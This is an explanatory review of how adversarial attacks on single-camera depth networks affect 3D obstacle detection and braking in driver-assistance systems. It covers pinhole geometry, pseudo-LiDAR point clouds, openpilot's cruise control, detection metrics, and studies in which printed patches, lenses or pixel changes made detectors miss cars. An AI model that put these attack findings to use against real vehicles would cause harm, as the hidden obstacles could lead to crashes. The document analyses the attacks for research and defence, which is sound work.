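# How attacks on camera depth estimates affect 3D obstacle detection and braking

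## How does a car with one camera judge distance?

Monocular depth estimation uses a single camera image to predict the distance to whatever each pixel shows. It interests carmakers because a camera is cheaper and smaller than sensors that measure range directly, such as radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner). A car that relies on one camera uses a neural network to estimate the gap to the vehicle ahead instead of measuring it, and the functions that keep a following distance or brake in an emergency act on that estimate. Someone who alters the scene, the lens or the image can make the estimated distance too long or too short. Whether this also changes what the car does depends on the software between the network and the brake.

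### Why one image does not fix distance

A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor, so the distance along each line of sight is lost. A small object close by and a large one far away can look the same in the image. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, could therefore photograph a 1:24 model of a Tesla with a phone instead of hiring a real car. At 83 cm, such a model fills as much of the image as the full-size car does at 20 m.

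For an object of known size the geometry is simple. In the pinhole model of a camera,

z = fH/h

where z is the distance, H the real height of the object, h its height in the image in pixels, and f the focal length of the camera, also in pixels. Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 1.5 m tall. If the car is 75 pixels tall in the image, it is 1,000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 m away. If it is 50 pixels tall, it is 30 m away.

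Calibration gives f, and software can measure h, but the network has to estimate H from the kind of object it recognises. A van 2 m tall that also covers 75 pixels is 26.7 m away, but a network that uses a height of 1.5 m will place it at 20 m, a quarter too near. Small errors in h also cause larger distance errors when the car is farther away. Measuring h as two pixels too small changes the estimate from 20 m to 20.5 m for a car at 20 m, and from 60 m to 65.2 m for a car at 60 m, where it is only 25 pixels tall.

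Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, showed that the formula has a systematic error even with perfect inputs. When a car is seen from behind, its outline is that of its rear, so the formula gives the distance to the rear rather than to the car's centre. The difference is half the car's extent along the line of sight, about 2.2 m for a car 4.4 m long. Detection benchmarks score the centre of the box, but a following car would hit the rear. Two studies that both report "distance" may differ by a couple of metres for this reason alone.

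Distance can also be estimated from where an object touches the road. On flat ground, the farther away the object is, the closer this contact point appears to the horizon. If the camera sits at height Y above the road and the contact point is y pixels below the horizon, the distance is fY/y. With the same camera mounted 1.5 m up, a car whose tyres touch the road 75 pixels below the horizon is again 20 m away. This method requires no knowledge of the object, but it assumes that the road is flat and that the camera's height and tilt do not change.

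Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which cues one network, MonoDepth, uses to estimate distance. They worked with KITTI, a standard set of road scenes recorded with cameras and a laser scanner, and pasted cars cut from some images into others. When they shrank a car but kept the point where it touched the road in place, the estimated distance did not change. When they moved the car up the picture without changing its size, the estimated distance increased, though it was slightly too large and varied more. MonoDepth evidently relied on the contact point with the road. It also corrected only partly for camera tilt. The depth maps reflected about 60 to 70% of a shift in the horizon, so the estimated distance to an obstacle changed when the camera pitched. When they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth's depth maps showed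 only flat road surface there.

That evidence comes from a single, old network, but in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) report signs of the same behaviour in a different design. They printed a pattern meant to make the network predict a very long distance. It had almost no effect near the bottom of the picture, where the network tends to predict short distances, and worked better near the top. An attack on a moving car may therefore succeed at one spot and fail a few metres further down the road.

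### Three routes from the image to the brake

Software can turn these cues into an obstacle distance in several ways. Three dominate the research on attacks, and they differ in how much processing a wrong distance goes through before it affects braking.

The longest route goes through a depth map, the grid of per-pixel distances that a depth network outputs. In *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*, Wang, Chao and colleagues (2018) computed a 3D position for every pixel from its distance and its place in the image. They gave the resulting point cloud, which they called pseudo-LiDAR, to detectors designed for laser scans. To make it resemble a laser scan, they removed points more than 1 m above the usual scanner position and gave every point the same reflectance. They argued that image-based detectors had done badly more because of how they represented depth than because the depth was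 poor. Detection accuracy within 30 m rose from 22% to 74%. Most of that work used two cameras. *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud* (2019) applied the idea to one camera and reported that the point cloud was much noisier than a laser scan.

The detector then draws a 3D box around each cluster of points that looks like a car. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame to calculate the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. A planner divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and it brakes when an obstacle is in the car's path and that time is too short. If the detector returns no box and no other part of the car reports an obstacle, the planner does not brake.

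A direct monocular 3D detector skips the separate depth map. It takes one image and outputs each object's 3D centre, width, height, length and heading. Each object gets a single depth, which many of these detectors calculate from the pinhole relation, using the object's height as predicted by the network and the height of its 2D box in the image. The detector that Zhang, Kumar and colleagues built is trained partly on a depth-map target, but it passes no depth map to a later stage. Once the detector has produced a box, the remaining steps before braking are the same as for pseudo-LiDAR: tracking, estimating closing speed and planning. In pseudo-LiDAR, depth errors can bend or scatter the point cloud, whereas in a direct detector a wrong depth shifts the whole box along the line of sight.

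Production driver assistance often uses a more direct method. The function is usually adaptive cruise control (ACC), which sets the speed to keep a safe gap to the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead in the same lane. ACC needs only the distance and relative speed of that vehicle, not a box around every parked car. This idea is more than a decade older than the attacks on it. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out how to compute both values from one camera and what accuracy the imaging geometry allows, and ran the system on a test vehicle. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues calculated the time to collision directly from a vehicle's size and position in the image.

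Researchers today most readily attack openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance product from comma.ai that owners fit to ordinary cars. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes its stages. A single network turns the camera image into thousands of numbers, including the distance and speed of the lead vehicle. A planner uses these to generate several speed profiles and picks the one with the lowest speed and risk. A controller then converts that profile into throttle or brake. According to *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024), openpilot combines the network's distance and speed estimates into one stopping distance before the planning stage, so an error in one can add to or cancel an error in the other.

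Openpilot can also combine the camera estimate with radar. The simulator that comma.ai provides has no radar, so openpilot relies on the camera estimate alone in any test run there.

A recent ablation shows how much avoiding collisions depends on the lead estimate. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted the current openpilot model to drive whole routes in reconstructed street scenes. Their software takes the lowest of three speeds: a set speed, a limit for the curve ahead, and a limit that openpilot's own controller derives from the lead estimate. With no attacker involved, the car ran into something in front through its own fault in about 15 of 433 scenes when the software used all three speeds, and in 76 when it ignored the lead limit. Because the software takes the lowest speed, a lead vehicle that seems too near slows the car once the lead limit becomes the lowest of the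 three. One that seems too far raises the lead limit, but the car speeds up only as far as the set speed or the curve limit allows.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision looks imminent, runs alongside cruise control. Zhou, Chen and colleagues noted that most AEB systems use radar together with the camera. A false camera distance that fools cruise control may therefore not fool AEB.

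### How to score a wrong distance

The absolute depth error is the estimated distance minus the true distance, in metres. The relative depth error is that difference divided by the true distance. Both are positive when the network places an object too far away and negative when it places it too near. If the network places a car at 23 m when it is really at 20 m, the absolute error is 3 m and the relative error is 15%. At 60 m, the same 3 m error is a relative error of 5%.

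Many papers report the average magnitude of the error or the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight. Both measures discard the sign of the error, which is the most useful part for a study of braking. A car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle may brake late or accelerate and hit it, while one that underestimates the distance may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, produced both kinds of error with a small lens in front of the camera. A concave lens shrinks the image of the car ahead, making it seem further away, and a convex lens enlarges the image, making the car seem closer. If the horizon lies near the middle of the image, the lens scales the car's height and the position of its contact point with the road by the same factor, so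 it should matter little which of these two cues the network relies on.

Detectors output boxes, so they need other measures. Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A detection counts as correct only if its IoU is above a set threshold, which for cars is usually 0.7 and sometimes 0.5. If the predicted box for a 4 m long car seen from behind has the right size and heading but is half a metre too far along the line of sight, the IoU is 0.78. If it is one metre too far, the IoU is 0.6, which passes the 0.5 threshold but not the 0.7 one. The largest shift allowed is roughly 0.7 m at the stricter threshold and 1.3 m at the looser one. At the 0.7 threshold, a relative distance error of 3.5% is therefore enough to make a detection count as wrong at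 20 m, and a little over 1% is enough at 60 m.

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance across all confidence levels. The detector assigns a confidence to each box it predicts. Accepting only the most confident boxes gives few false alarms but misses many cars, and accepting more boxes finds more cars but raises more false alarms. AP averages the share of correct boxes over this range, at a given IoU threshold. Single-camera detectors have low scores even without an attacker. On the official KITTI test, the detector of Zhang, Kumar and colleagues scored 20.55% for cars of moderate difficulty at a threshold of 0.7, the best result at the time among detectors that use no extra data. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the same set of predicted boxes scored 12.03% at 0.7 and 34.11% at the looser threshold of 0.5.

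A fall in AP under attack is therefore hard to interpret as a loss of safety. A box placed one metre too far back counts as a failure at the 0.7 threshold, but a planner would still brake for it. Target loss, where the detector completely misses an attacked object that it reports when there is no attack, is closer to what matters on the road.

### Kinds of attack, and what the first studies measured

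Attackers can change pixels in the image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, but this requires access to the car's software or internal network. They can attach a printed patch to an obstacle or cover the whole vehicle with a printed texture. They can put a misleading object in the scene, such as a flat picture that resembles a car. They can also tamper with the lens, for example by adding lenses or, more crudely, by scratching the camera's cover. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested such scratches against three depth networks and three monocular 3D detectors. These attacks differ a lot in the access they require and in how they persist. A scratch stays in every frame but can't be adjusted afterward, while software can recompute a pixel change for each image.

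In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed pixels in KITTI road images to try to make four depth networks place cars, pedestrians and riders 100 m away. The attack raised the average estimated distance to these targets from about 21 m to 57 m for the most robust network and nearly 80 m for the most vulnerable. For one car at 11.4 m, they could set the estimate anywhere from 4.4 m to 80.8 m while the rest of the depth map hardly changed.

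Those figures are for an attacker who knows the network exactly. When pixel changes computed on one network were tried on another in the same study, most of the effect disappeared. With the method that did best overall, the average estimated distance to the target was between 23 and 27 m in eleven of twelve pairings and 35.5 m in the remaining one. The jump from 20 m to 80 m shows that large errors are possible, but it is much larger than the error to expect in a car whose software the attacker has never seen.

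The study also evaluated only the depth map, without feeding it to a detector, tracker or brake. Its score for these targets was the mean depth over each target's pixels. A mean of 80 m could equally come from a car that appears intact at 80 m or from a smear of points in which no detector would find a car.

In the same year, Yamanaka and colleagues tried the attack in the physical world, using printed patches designed to produce depth estimates of 3 m or 150 m. They judged success by how the depth map looked around the patch. The attack worked easily on one of their two networks and mostly failed on the other.

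Four years later, Zheng and colleagues covered entire simulated vehicles with a texture and measured the mean change in estimated depth from viewpoints 3 to 15 m away. They compared each estimate with the same network's estimate for the plain vehicle, not with the true distance. The mean change was 12.75 m on one network and 2.24 m on another that was trained to cope with bad weather. On the more vulnerable network, only about half of the vehicle's pixels, on average, changed by 10 m or more, although Zheng and colleagues wrote that the vehicle vanishes, and it does fade into the background in their depth map images. The experiment didn't include a 3D detector, so it is unknown whether one would miss the vehicle, put it in the wrong place, or locate it correctly.

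A later stage may amplify the error. For example, the points of a car may be so scattered that the detector returns no box and misses the car. A later stage may also pass the error on, as when cruise control follows too closely because a 20 m gap was estimated as 24 m. Or it may absorb the error, because the system uses the radar's distance instead of the camera's, or because at that speed the planner would brake just as hard for 24 m as for 20 m. Which of these happens, at which stage, and for what size and direction of error?

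## What does a wrong depth map do to a pseudo-LiDAR point cloud?

A pseudo-LiDAR system turns each pixel of the depth map into one 3D point. Call the pixel's column u and its row v, and let cx and cy be the column and row where the camera's optical axis crosses the image. If the depth network assigns the pixel a distance z, the point lies z metres ahead of the camera, x metres to its right and y metres below it, with

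x = (u − cx)z/f

y = (v − cy)z/f

where f is the focal length in pixels. Wang and colleagues used these equations in the original pseudo-LiDAR system, and later systems have kept them.

Because x and y are proportional to z, a wrong depth also moves a point sideways and vertically. Multiplying z by k multiplies all three coordinates by k, so the point moves along its ray, the straight line from the camera through that pixel. If the depth of every pixel on a car is multiplied by the same k, the car's point cloud is k times as far away and k times as wide, tall and long, but it still projects onto the same pixels in the image.

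### An enlarged car, partly underground

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall is 7 m ahead of a camera that sits 1.65 m above a flat road, and the depth network places it at 14 m. The car's point cloud is then 3.6 m wide and 3 m tall. The bottoms of the wheels are 3.3 m below the camera in the cloud instead of 1.65 m, which puts them 1.65 m under the road. The roof in the cloud is 0.3 m below the camera, or 1.35 m above the road, so more than half of the cloud's height is underground.

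A depth estimate that is too short has the opposite effect. If the same car is 14 m away and the network places it at 7 m, its point cloud is 0.9 m wide and its wheels are about 0.8 m above the road.

Real errors need not scale every depth by the same factor. If the network adds 7 m to every pixel instead of doubling the distance, the rear of the car looks the same as it did with doubling, but a visible flank does not. Suppose the flank is 4 m long and runs parallel to the road, 2 m to the side of the optical axis. Its near end moves from 7 m to 14 m away and ends up 4 m to the side, while its far end moves from 11 m to 18 m away and ends up only 3.3 m to the side. The flank now points about 10 degrees inwards, towards the optical axis, so a detector that fits a box to it would also get the car's heading wrong.

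### Would a detector still accept the car?

Wang and colleagues chose the point cloud because an object has the same size in it at any distance, whereas a distant car is small in an image. With the same depth network and detector, AP for cars at the 0.7 threshold was 37.9% when the detector received a bird's-eye view of the cloud, and 6.6% when it received the 3D information as extra layers of the camera image.

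That advantage depends on the depth being right. The average KITTI car is 1.63 m wide and 3.53 m long, according to *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A detector trained on such cars has had few or no training examples that are 3.6 m wide and extend into the ground. It may classify the cloud as something other than a car, or give the box a confidence score too low for it to be reported. This is an inference from geometry, as Wang and colleagues and their successors did not test whether a detector still returned a box when a single car was enlarged.

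Ajadalu (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues*, trained PointRCNN, a detector that works directly on points, once on full scenes and once on clouds missing most of the road and background. For KITTI's "easy" cars, which are large in the image and mostly unobstructed, AP fell from 11.88% with full scenes to 3.88% with the reduced clouds. PointRCNN apparently uses the road to place cars, which would make a half-buried car harder to handle. This evidence is indirect and weak, because the reduced clouds also had more than twice as many points, and AP for cars of moderate difficulty fell only from 10.50% to 9.81%.

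The detector's design matters at least as much. Frustum PointNet, one of the two detectors that Wang and colleagues tried, first uses a 2D detector to find the car in the camera image. It then collects the 3D points that project into the 2D box, and a second network fits a 3D box to them. A distorted cloud cannot stop the 2D detector from finding the car, so the more likely failure is a 3D box in the wrong place.

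A misplaced box may also keep a high confidence. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, pointed out that existing pseudo-LiDAR methods took their confidence from the 2D detector, which has no information about the quality of the 3D box. They added a branch that estimates this quality from the point cloud, and AP for cars at moderate difficulty on the official KITTI test rose from 8.47% to 11.04%. This change could either help or harm braking. If a low 3D confidence pushes a badly misplaced car below the reporting threshold, the planner receives no car instead of one at the wrong distance.

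Filtering may remove a car's points before they reach the detector. Ajadalu discarded all points with an estimated depth below 1 m or above 60 m. The pixel attack by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues raised average estimates to nearly 80 m on the most vulnerable network, which would leave such a system with few points on the target, if any. Wang and colleagues discarded points more than 1 m above the scanner, and this limit can also remove parts of a vehicle. In the example, the roof of a 2.5 m tall van is 0.85 m above the camera, and doubling the estimated depth raises it to 1.7 m. If the scanner and camera are at about the same height, the limit removes the points at the top of the van.

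### Other shapes of error

A common depth error places all of a car's points too far back or too far forward. This is close to multiplying their depths by a single factor, which rarely happens exactly. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang et al., 2019) studied this error with two cameras and found that the system detected cars reliably but put the entire car at the wrong depth. In one of its examples, the points form a recognisable car about 2 m from the real one.

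A depth estimate that is 2 m too long distorts the shape of a near car more than that of a distant one. At 40 m, the relative error is 5%. A car 1.8 m wide becomes 1.89 m wide and its wheels appear 8 cm below the road surface. These changes may have little effect on a detector, so it should still return a confident box of nearly the right size, 2 m too far back. At 7 m, the relative error is 29%. The car becomes 2.3 m wide, its wheels appear almost half a metre below the road, and both the size of the box and its confidence become uncertain. A 2 m error is therefore more likely to make the detector miss a near car than a distant one, which it would probably still detect but in the wrong place.

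An error that affects only part of the car tears or stretches the cloud. A patch produces such errors, and *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues) reports that the affected area can be larger than the patch itself. If half the pixels on a car's rear stay at 7 m and the other half move to 14 m, the cloud consists of two pieces 7 m apart, with the farther piece at double scale. A detector might fit a normal box to the near piece and get the distance right, stretch a box across both, or return nothing. Geometry alone doesn't determine which will happen, so a mean depth error is least informative in this case.

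Depth maps often have blurred edges even without an attack. Depth networks tend to smooth the jump in depth between a car and whatever is behind it, so pixels near the car's outline get intermediate distances and become a trail of points behind the car in the cloud. According to *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud*, this "long tail" makes the car's size hard to estimate, while misalignment of the whole cloud makes its position hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues exaggerated the blurring by averaging a depth map over squares of 51 × 51 pixels, which stretched the cars so far out of proportion that locating them precisely became practically impossible.

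The same single-camera study tested a remedy for each problem. To cut off the tail, it selected points with the car's outline in the image instead of a rectangle around it, which raised AP for moderate cars from 18.2% to 19.8% at the 0.7 threshold. To correct the position, it adjusted the 3D box until its projection matched the car in the image, which raised AP from 42.5% to 46.6% at the 0.5 threshold. The second remedy cannot correct a car whose size and distance are scaled up equally, because a box twice as large and twice as far away has the same projection. It can help only if the detector returns a box of roughly normal size, which would look too small in the image at 14 m.

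Scattered noise, where single points land far from the surface they belong to, affects some detectors more than others. Wang and colleagues compared two stereo depth networks, PSMNet and DispNet-C. On KITTI's own depth measure, PSMNet had an error of 1.86% and DispNet-C 4.32%. PSMNet also gave a higher AP with the detector AVOD, which first groups points into small cells (27.4% against 26.2%), but a lower AP with Frustum PointNet, which processes the points directly (26.7% against 29.2%). They suspected that a few extreme outliers caused the lower result. A depth network with a smaller average error can therefore make a worse point cloud for a given detector.

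When all distances in the scene are too long by the same factor, the road sinks along with the cars, so the wheels stay on it, but the cars are still too large. The road's height matters for AVOD, which needs the position of the ground as an input. Wang and colleagues looked for the ground among points 1.5 to 1.86 m below the camera. With the camera 1.65 m above the road, the road leaves this band once distances are more than about 13% too long or 9% too short.

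A lens in front of the camera also affects the whole scene, but the equations predict a different cloud. A concave lens that halves the image of a car also halves its offset from the centre of the image. If the network responds by doubling the distance, the two changes cancel in x and y. The rear of the car keeps its normal width and its wheels stay on the road, but the car appears at 14 m instead of 7 m. If the lens covers the whole view and the network responds to size in this way, the lens attack by Zhou, Yan and colleagues should give the detector a believable car at the wrong distance, whereas a patch would give it a car with a distorted shape. This inference also needs testing.

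### How far a box can shift before it stops counting

The limits of roughly 0.7 m and 1.3 m for a 4 m car follow from a short formula. Suppose that the box has the right size and heading, and only its distance is wrong. For a car seen from behind, let L be its length and d the shift. The true and predicted boxes share a stretch of length L − d and together cover a length of L + d. Their width and height cancel, which leaves

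IoU = (L − d)/(L + d)

Solving for the shift at which IoU equals a threshold t gives

d = L(1 − t)/(1 + t)

For the 4 m car, this gives:

| IoU threshold | Largest shift | Relative error at 7 m | Relative error at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 m | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 m | 19.0% | 3.8% |

Ma and colleagues applied the same formula to the average KITTI car and calculated a tolerance of 0.62 m for the 0.7 threshold. They describe this as the maximum, because a shift along the car's longest side reduces the overlap least. If a car stands across the road, its 1.8 m width lies along the line of sight, and its box fails the 0.7 threshold after a shift of only 0.32 m.

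The formula also assumes that the box does not grow. If a car 7 m away appears 10% too far away, its box shifts by 0.7 m and just passes, with an IoU of 0.70. If the detector also makes the box 10% wider and taller to fit the enlarged cloud, with its bottom below the road, the IoU falls to 0.59.

At 35 m, a relative error of 10% shifts the box by 3.5 m, five times the limit at the stricter threshold, so the benchmark counts both a false alarm and a missed car. Yet the planner still receives a car in its lane, at 38.5 m instead of 35 m. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) proposes a score for such cases, and the robotaxi company Waymo adopted it for a competition. Before computing the IoU, the score moves each predicted box along the line of sight to the true distance, if the error is within a set percentage of that distance. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, the box for a car at 50 m may be up to 5 m off.

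Once the tolerance exceeded 10%, camera-based detectors could outperform popular LiDAR-based ones on this score. Many of their apparent misses were therefore cars they had detected but placed at the wrong distance. Like RMSE, however, the score doesn't depend on the sign of the error. It also still penalizes a deformed box. If a box is twice as wide and twice as tall as the car, the car fills at most a quarter of it, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.25 wherever the box is moved.

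### What ordinary depth error costs

Even without an attacker, depth error accounts for much of the gap between pseudo-LiDAR and real laser scans. Simonelli and colleagues took the boxes from Wang and colleagues' single-camera system and replaced only the predicted distance of each box with the true one. AP for moderate-difficulty cars rose from 12.40% to 35.15%. Replacing only the size raised it to 14.50%, and replacing only the heading raised it to 13.39%.

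The damage grows quickly with distance. For PSMNet, which estimates depth from two cameras, You et al. measured a median depth error of 4 cm within 10 m, 0.83 m between 30 and 40 m, and 1.24 m between 40 and 50 m. The median passes the 0.7 m limit at around 30 m. With PointRCNN as the detector, AP was 54.0% for cars within 30 m and 6.9% for cars between 30 and 50 m, compared with 84.0% and 51.5% on real laser scans. *RefinedMPL* (2019), which uses a single camera, likewise reports that depth quality drops sharply with distance and that distant cars shift by uneven amounts. It also reports that depth maps that looked accurate could still give the wrong heading for cars at an angle.

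Simonelli and colleagues also came close to measuring how AP responds to depth error. Wang and colleagues had warned of an overlap between training and evaluation images, and Simonelli and colleagues found that the depth network behind the first pseudo-LiDAR results had trained on 1,226 of the 3,769 images used to evaluate detection. To test the effect, they trained another depth network twice, once on the usual images and once only on images taken at least 200 m from any detection image. On the same evaluation images, the average relative depth error rose from 7.2% to 10.5%. AP for moderate cars fell from 13.40% to 9.35% with Wang and colleagues' detector, and from 18.22% to 10.55% with the newer PatchNet. An increase of about three percentage points in depth error thus accompanied a 30 to 42% relative drop in AP.

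On the official test images, which neither depth network had seen, Wang and colleagues' detector scored 6.40% with the first network and 6.86% with the second. These results show how much the usual evaluation inflates the detector's scores. An attack study that starts from the inflated scores may report a larger drop than the same attack would cause on unfamiliar roads.

Since whole cars tend to shift together, a few accurate measurements can correct many points. Yurong You and colleagues added a simulated laser scanner with only four beams, too few to show the shape of a car. Their method first expresses each point's depth as a weighted sum of the depths of its ten nearest neighbours. It then sets the points that the laser hit to their measured depth and solves for the rest, keeping the weights fixed. If the laser shows that one point on an isolated car is 2 m too far back, the method moves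 the whole car forward by 2 m and keeps its shape. AP for moderate cars rose from 50.1% to 63.8%, compared with 56.1% when they corrected only the points that the laser hit. In *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*, Qian, Garg and colleagues (2020) improved the system without extra sensors by training the depth network and the detector together.

A better depth network does not automatically improve detection. Ajadalu compared NeWCRFs, a model trained for metric distances in driving scenes, with a version of the general-purpose model Depth Anything V2 tuned for outdoor distances. Ajadalu trained a separate PointRCNN detector on each network's point clouds, using the same settings. AP for moderate-difficulty cars was 10.50% with NeWCRFs and 9.79% with Depth Anything V2 at the 0.7 threshold, and 19.06% and 17.85% at the 0.5 threshold. Changing the depth network lowered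 AP by 0.71 percentage points, while replacing each point's brightness with a car-likelihood score lowered it by 4.77. These results contradict Ajadalu's conclusion that the choice of depth network matters more than any extra information attached to the points. In the bird's-eye view, which ignores height, using the car-likelihood score made almost no difference, so the boxes probably had the wrong height or vertical position.

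Ajadalu also checked how often the median depth inside a car's 2D box was within 1.5 m of the true distance. For cars within 20 m, the rate was 60.6% with NeWCRFs and 59.8% with Depth Anything V2. Even a perfect depth map could fail this test, because the true distance is measured to the car's centre, almost 1.8 m beyond the rear of an average KITTI car. Pedestrians are thin enough to avoid this problem, and the networks differed far more on them, with 67.7% for NeWCRFs and 18.9% for Depth Anything V2 within 20 m. Ajadalu ran the 3D detector only on cars, so it is unknown how many pedestrians the detector would miss because of this difference.

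## How often does an attacked car vanish from a pseudo-LiDAR detector?

An attacked car nearly always vanishes from a pseudo-LiDAR detector, at least at short range and with the depth networks of a few years ago. Cheng and colleagues (2022) made a patch that disturbed an area of the depth map larger than the patch itself, then gave the disturbed maps to a 3D detector. With a patch on one ninth of the car's rear, the detector missed the car in 93 to 98 of 100 scenes, depending on the depth network. Most later papers on attacking depth networks report only the effect on the depth map.

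### One patch, three depth networks

Cheng and colleagues attacked Monodepth2, Depth Hints and ManyDepth, which all learned depth from video and stereo pairs instead of laser measurements. They optimised a patch for each network to make the whole car seem as far away as possible. They pasted a photograph of the car, with and without the patch, into 100 KITTI street scenes at a distance of 7 m. They chose 7 m as the braking distance at 25 mph, the shortest distance at which a car at that speed can detect an obstacle and still avoid a crash.

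Cheng and colleagues used PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns and detects objects in the resulting top-down grid. They retrained it from scratch on point clouds from Monodepth2 because the original version, trained on laser scans, does not work on pseudo-LiDAR, where the points have a different density and distribution. The retrained detector reached a mean AP of 61.04% for cars on KITTI, but they did not state the IoU threshold. The threshold was probably loose, or the score covered only easy cars. In Ajadalu's comparison of single-camera detectors on KITTI, none scored above 53% for moderate cars at the 0.5 threshold, or above 34% for cars of any difficulty at 0.7.

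The retrained detector found the unpatched car in all 100 scenes. Cheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector found the unpatched car but missed the patched one (target loss). The depth error in the table is the average difference between the network's depth estimates with and without the patch, taken over the car's pixels.

| Depth network | Mean depth error, patch on 1/9 of the rear | Target loss, 1/9 | Target loss, 2/9 | Target loss, 1/3 |
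|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 16.84 m | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Depth Hints | 15.23 m | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| ManyDepth | 6.31 m | 98% | 100% | 100% |

### Why the smallest error went with the most losses

The detector lost the most cars with ManyDepth, although that network had by far the smallest depth error of the three. The exact order may be due to chance, since loss rates of 93% and 98% differ by only five scenes. Two networks with the same true loss rate would show a gap that large about one time in six. Still, the table shows that a depth error less than half as large gave no visible protection.

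The most likely reason is saturation. For a car 7 m away, an error of 6.31 m is 90% of the distance. If the whole car shifted by that much, its point cloud would be almost twice the normal size and partly underground. Once PointPillars misses such a car, moving it another 10 m back makes no difference. A depth error well below 6 m may be enough to lose the car, but all three results fall in the range where larger errors no longer cause more misses.

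Cheng and colleagues also tried the patch in nine fixed positions on the car's rear, which gave mean depth errors between 1.12 m and 14.95 m across the three networks. Running the detector on these patches could have shown where the rate of vanished cars rises steeply with depth error, but they ran it only on the patches in optimised positions, where the errors were largest.

The mean also doesn't show how much of the car the error covers. The full method changed Monodepth2's depth estimates by 10 m or more for 65% of the car's pixels. A weaker version of the attack gave a mean error of 6.38 m, almost the same as ManyDepth's, but changed the estimates by 10 m or more for only 16% of the pixels.

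ManyDepth was also the least disturbed network in a later test that measured how much of an object the error covered. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, attacked the same three networks by altering a tenth of the pixels on an object. About 66% of the object's pixels stayed within 25% of the clean estimate on ManyDepth, compared with 59% on Depth Hints and 51% on Monodepth2. These results do not support the idea that ManyDepth's smaller error covered more of the car, although altering scattered pixels is a different attack from applying a patch.

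Another possible reason is a mismatch between the detector and the depth network. PointPillars was trained only on point clouds from Monodepth2, so clouds from the other two networks were outside its training data even without a patch. It still detected every unpatched car, but perhaps with less confidence. If so, a smaller distortion would be enough to push that confidence below the reporting threshold. Cheng and colleagues did not report confidences. The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because Depth Hints had the same disadvantage and the lowest loss rate.

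Retraining the detector for each depth network would remove this doubt. Gurram and López (2023) did this in *On the Metrics for Evaluating Monocular Depth Estimation*, using eight depth networks and three detectors, without any attack. Mean relative depth error ranked the networks in roughly the same order as detection accuracy did. Mean error is therefore a reasonable guide to detection accuracy for ordinary depth networks, whose errors are moderate and spread over whole scenes, but these results don't show that it predicts what happens to a single patched car.

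An attack that causes a smaller depth error may make a car vanish more often. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, designed one patch to make a car appear as far away as possible and another to give it the same depth as the background. On Monodepth2, the first caused a mean error of 19.18 m and the second 11.66 m. The second should hide the car better from a detector that uses only points, because a car that merges with the background leaves no separate cluster to find. This is a prediction, since they measured only depth.

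The 16.84 m in the table is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report two other mean errors for Monodepth2 in their appendix, apparently with the same kind of patch: 12.84 m for a black SUV, and 7.69 m at the default setting in a test of how natural the patch looks. Zhao and colleagues got 7.19 m when they ran the published code on their own scenes. Different cars and scenes may account for the spread. ManyDepth still had the smallest error, 5.88 m, in the appendix test that covered all three networks. But if 7 or 8 m is typical for Monodepth2, the puzzle is much smaller.

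### On the road

Cheng and colleagues then printed a patch made to attack Monodepth2 and stuck it on the back of a 2016 BMW X1. They followed the BMW at 7 to 10 m in a second car and filmed it with an iPhone 11. They drove each of three routes twice, first without the patch and then with it, and ran Monodepth2 and PointPillars on five frames from each second of video. They calculated the true distance from the BMW's known height, using the pinhole formula.

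| Route | Mean depth error, plain | Mean depth error, patched | Frames with the car detected, plain | Frames with the car detected, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 m | 6.73 m | 469 of 477 (98.32%) | 45 of 468 (9.62%) |
| 2 | 0.77 m | 8.92 m | 354 of 412 (85.92%) | 11 of 408 (2.70%) |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 7.68 m | 348 of 402 (86.57%) | 10 of 402 (2.49%) |
| All | 0.64 m | 7.77 m | 1,171 of 1,291 (90.70%) | 66 of 1,278 (5.16%) |

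This is the best evidence for saturation. The depth network and the detector were the same as in the first row of the scene test, so there was no mismatch between them. The mean error was less than half as large (7.77 m instead of 16.84 m), yet the patch removed about 94% of the detections that the plain car received, compared with 95% in the pasted scenes. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different reference distances and the car on the road was sometimes a little farther away.

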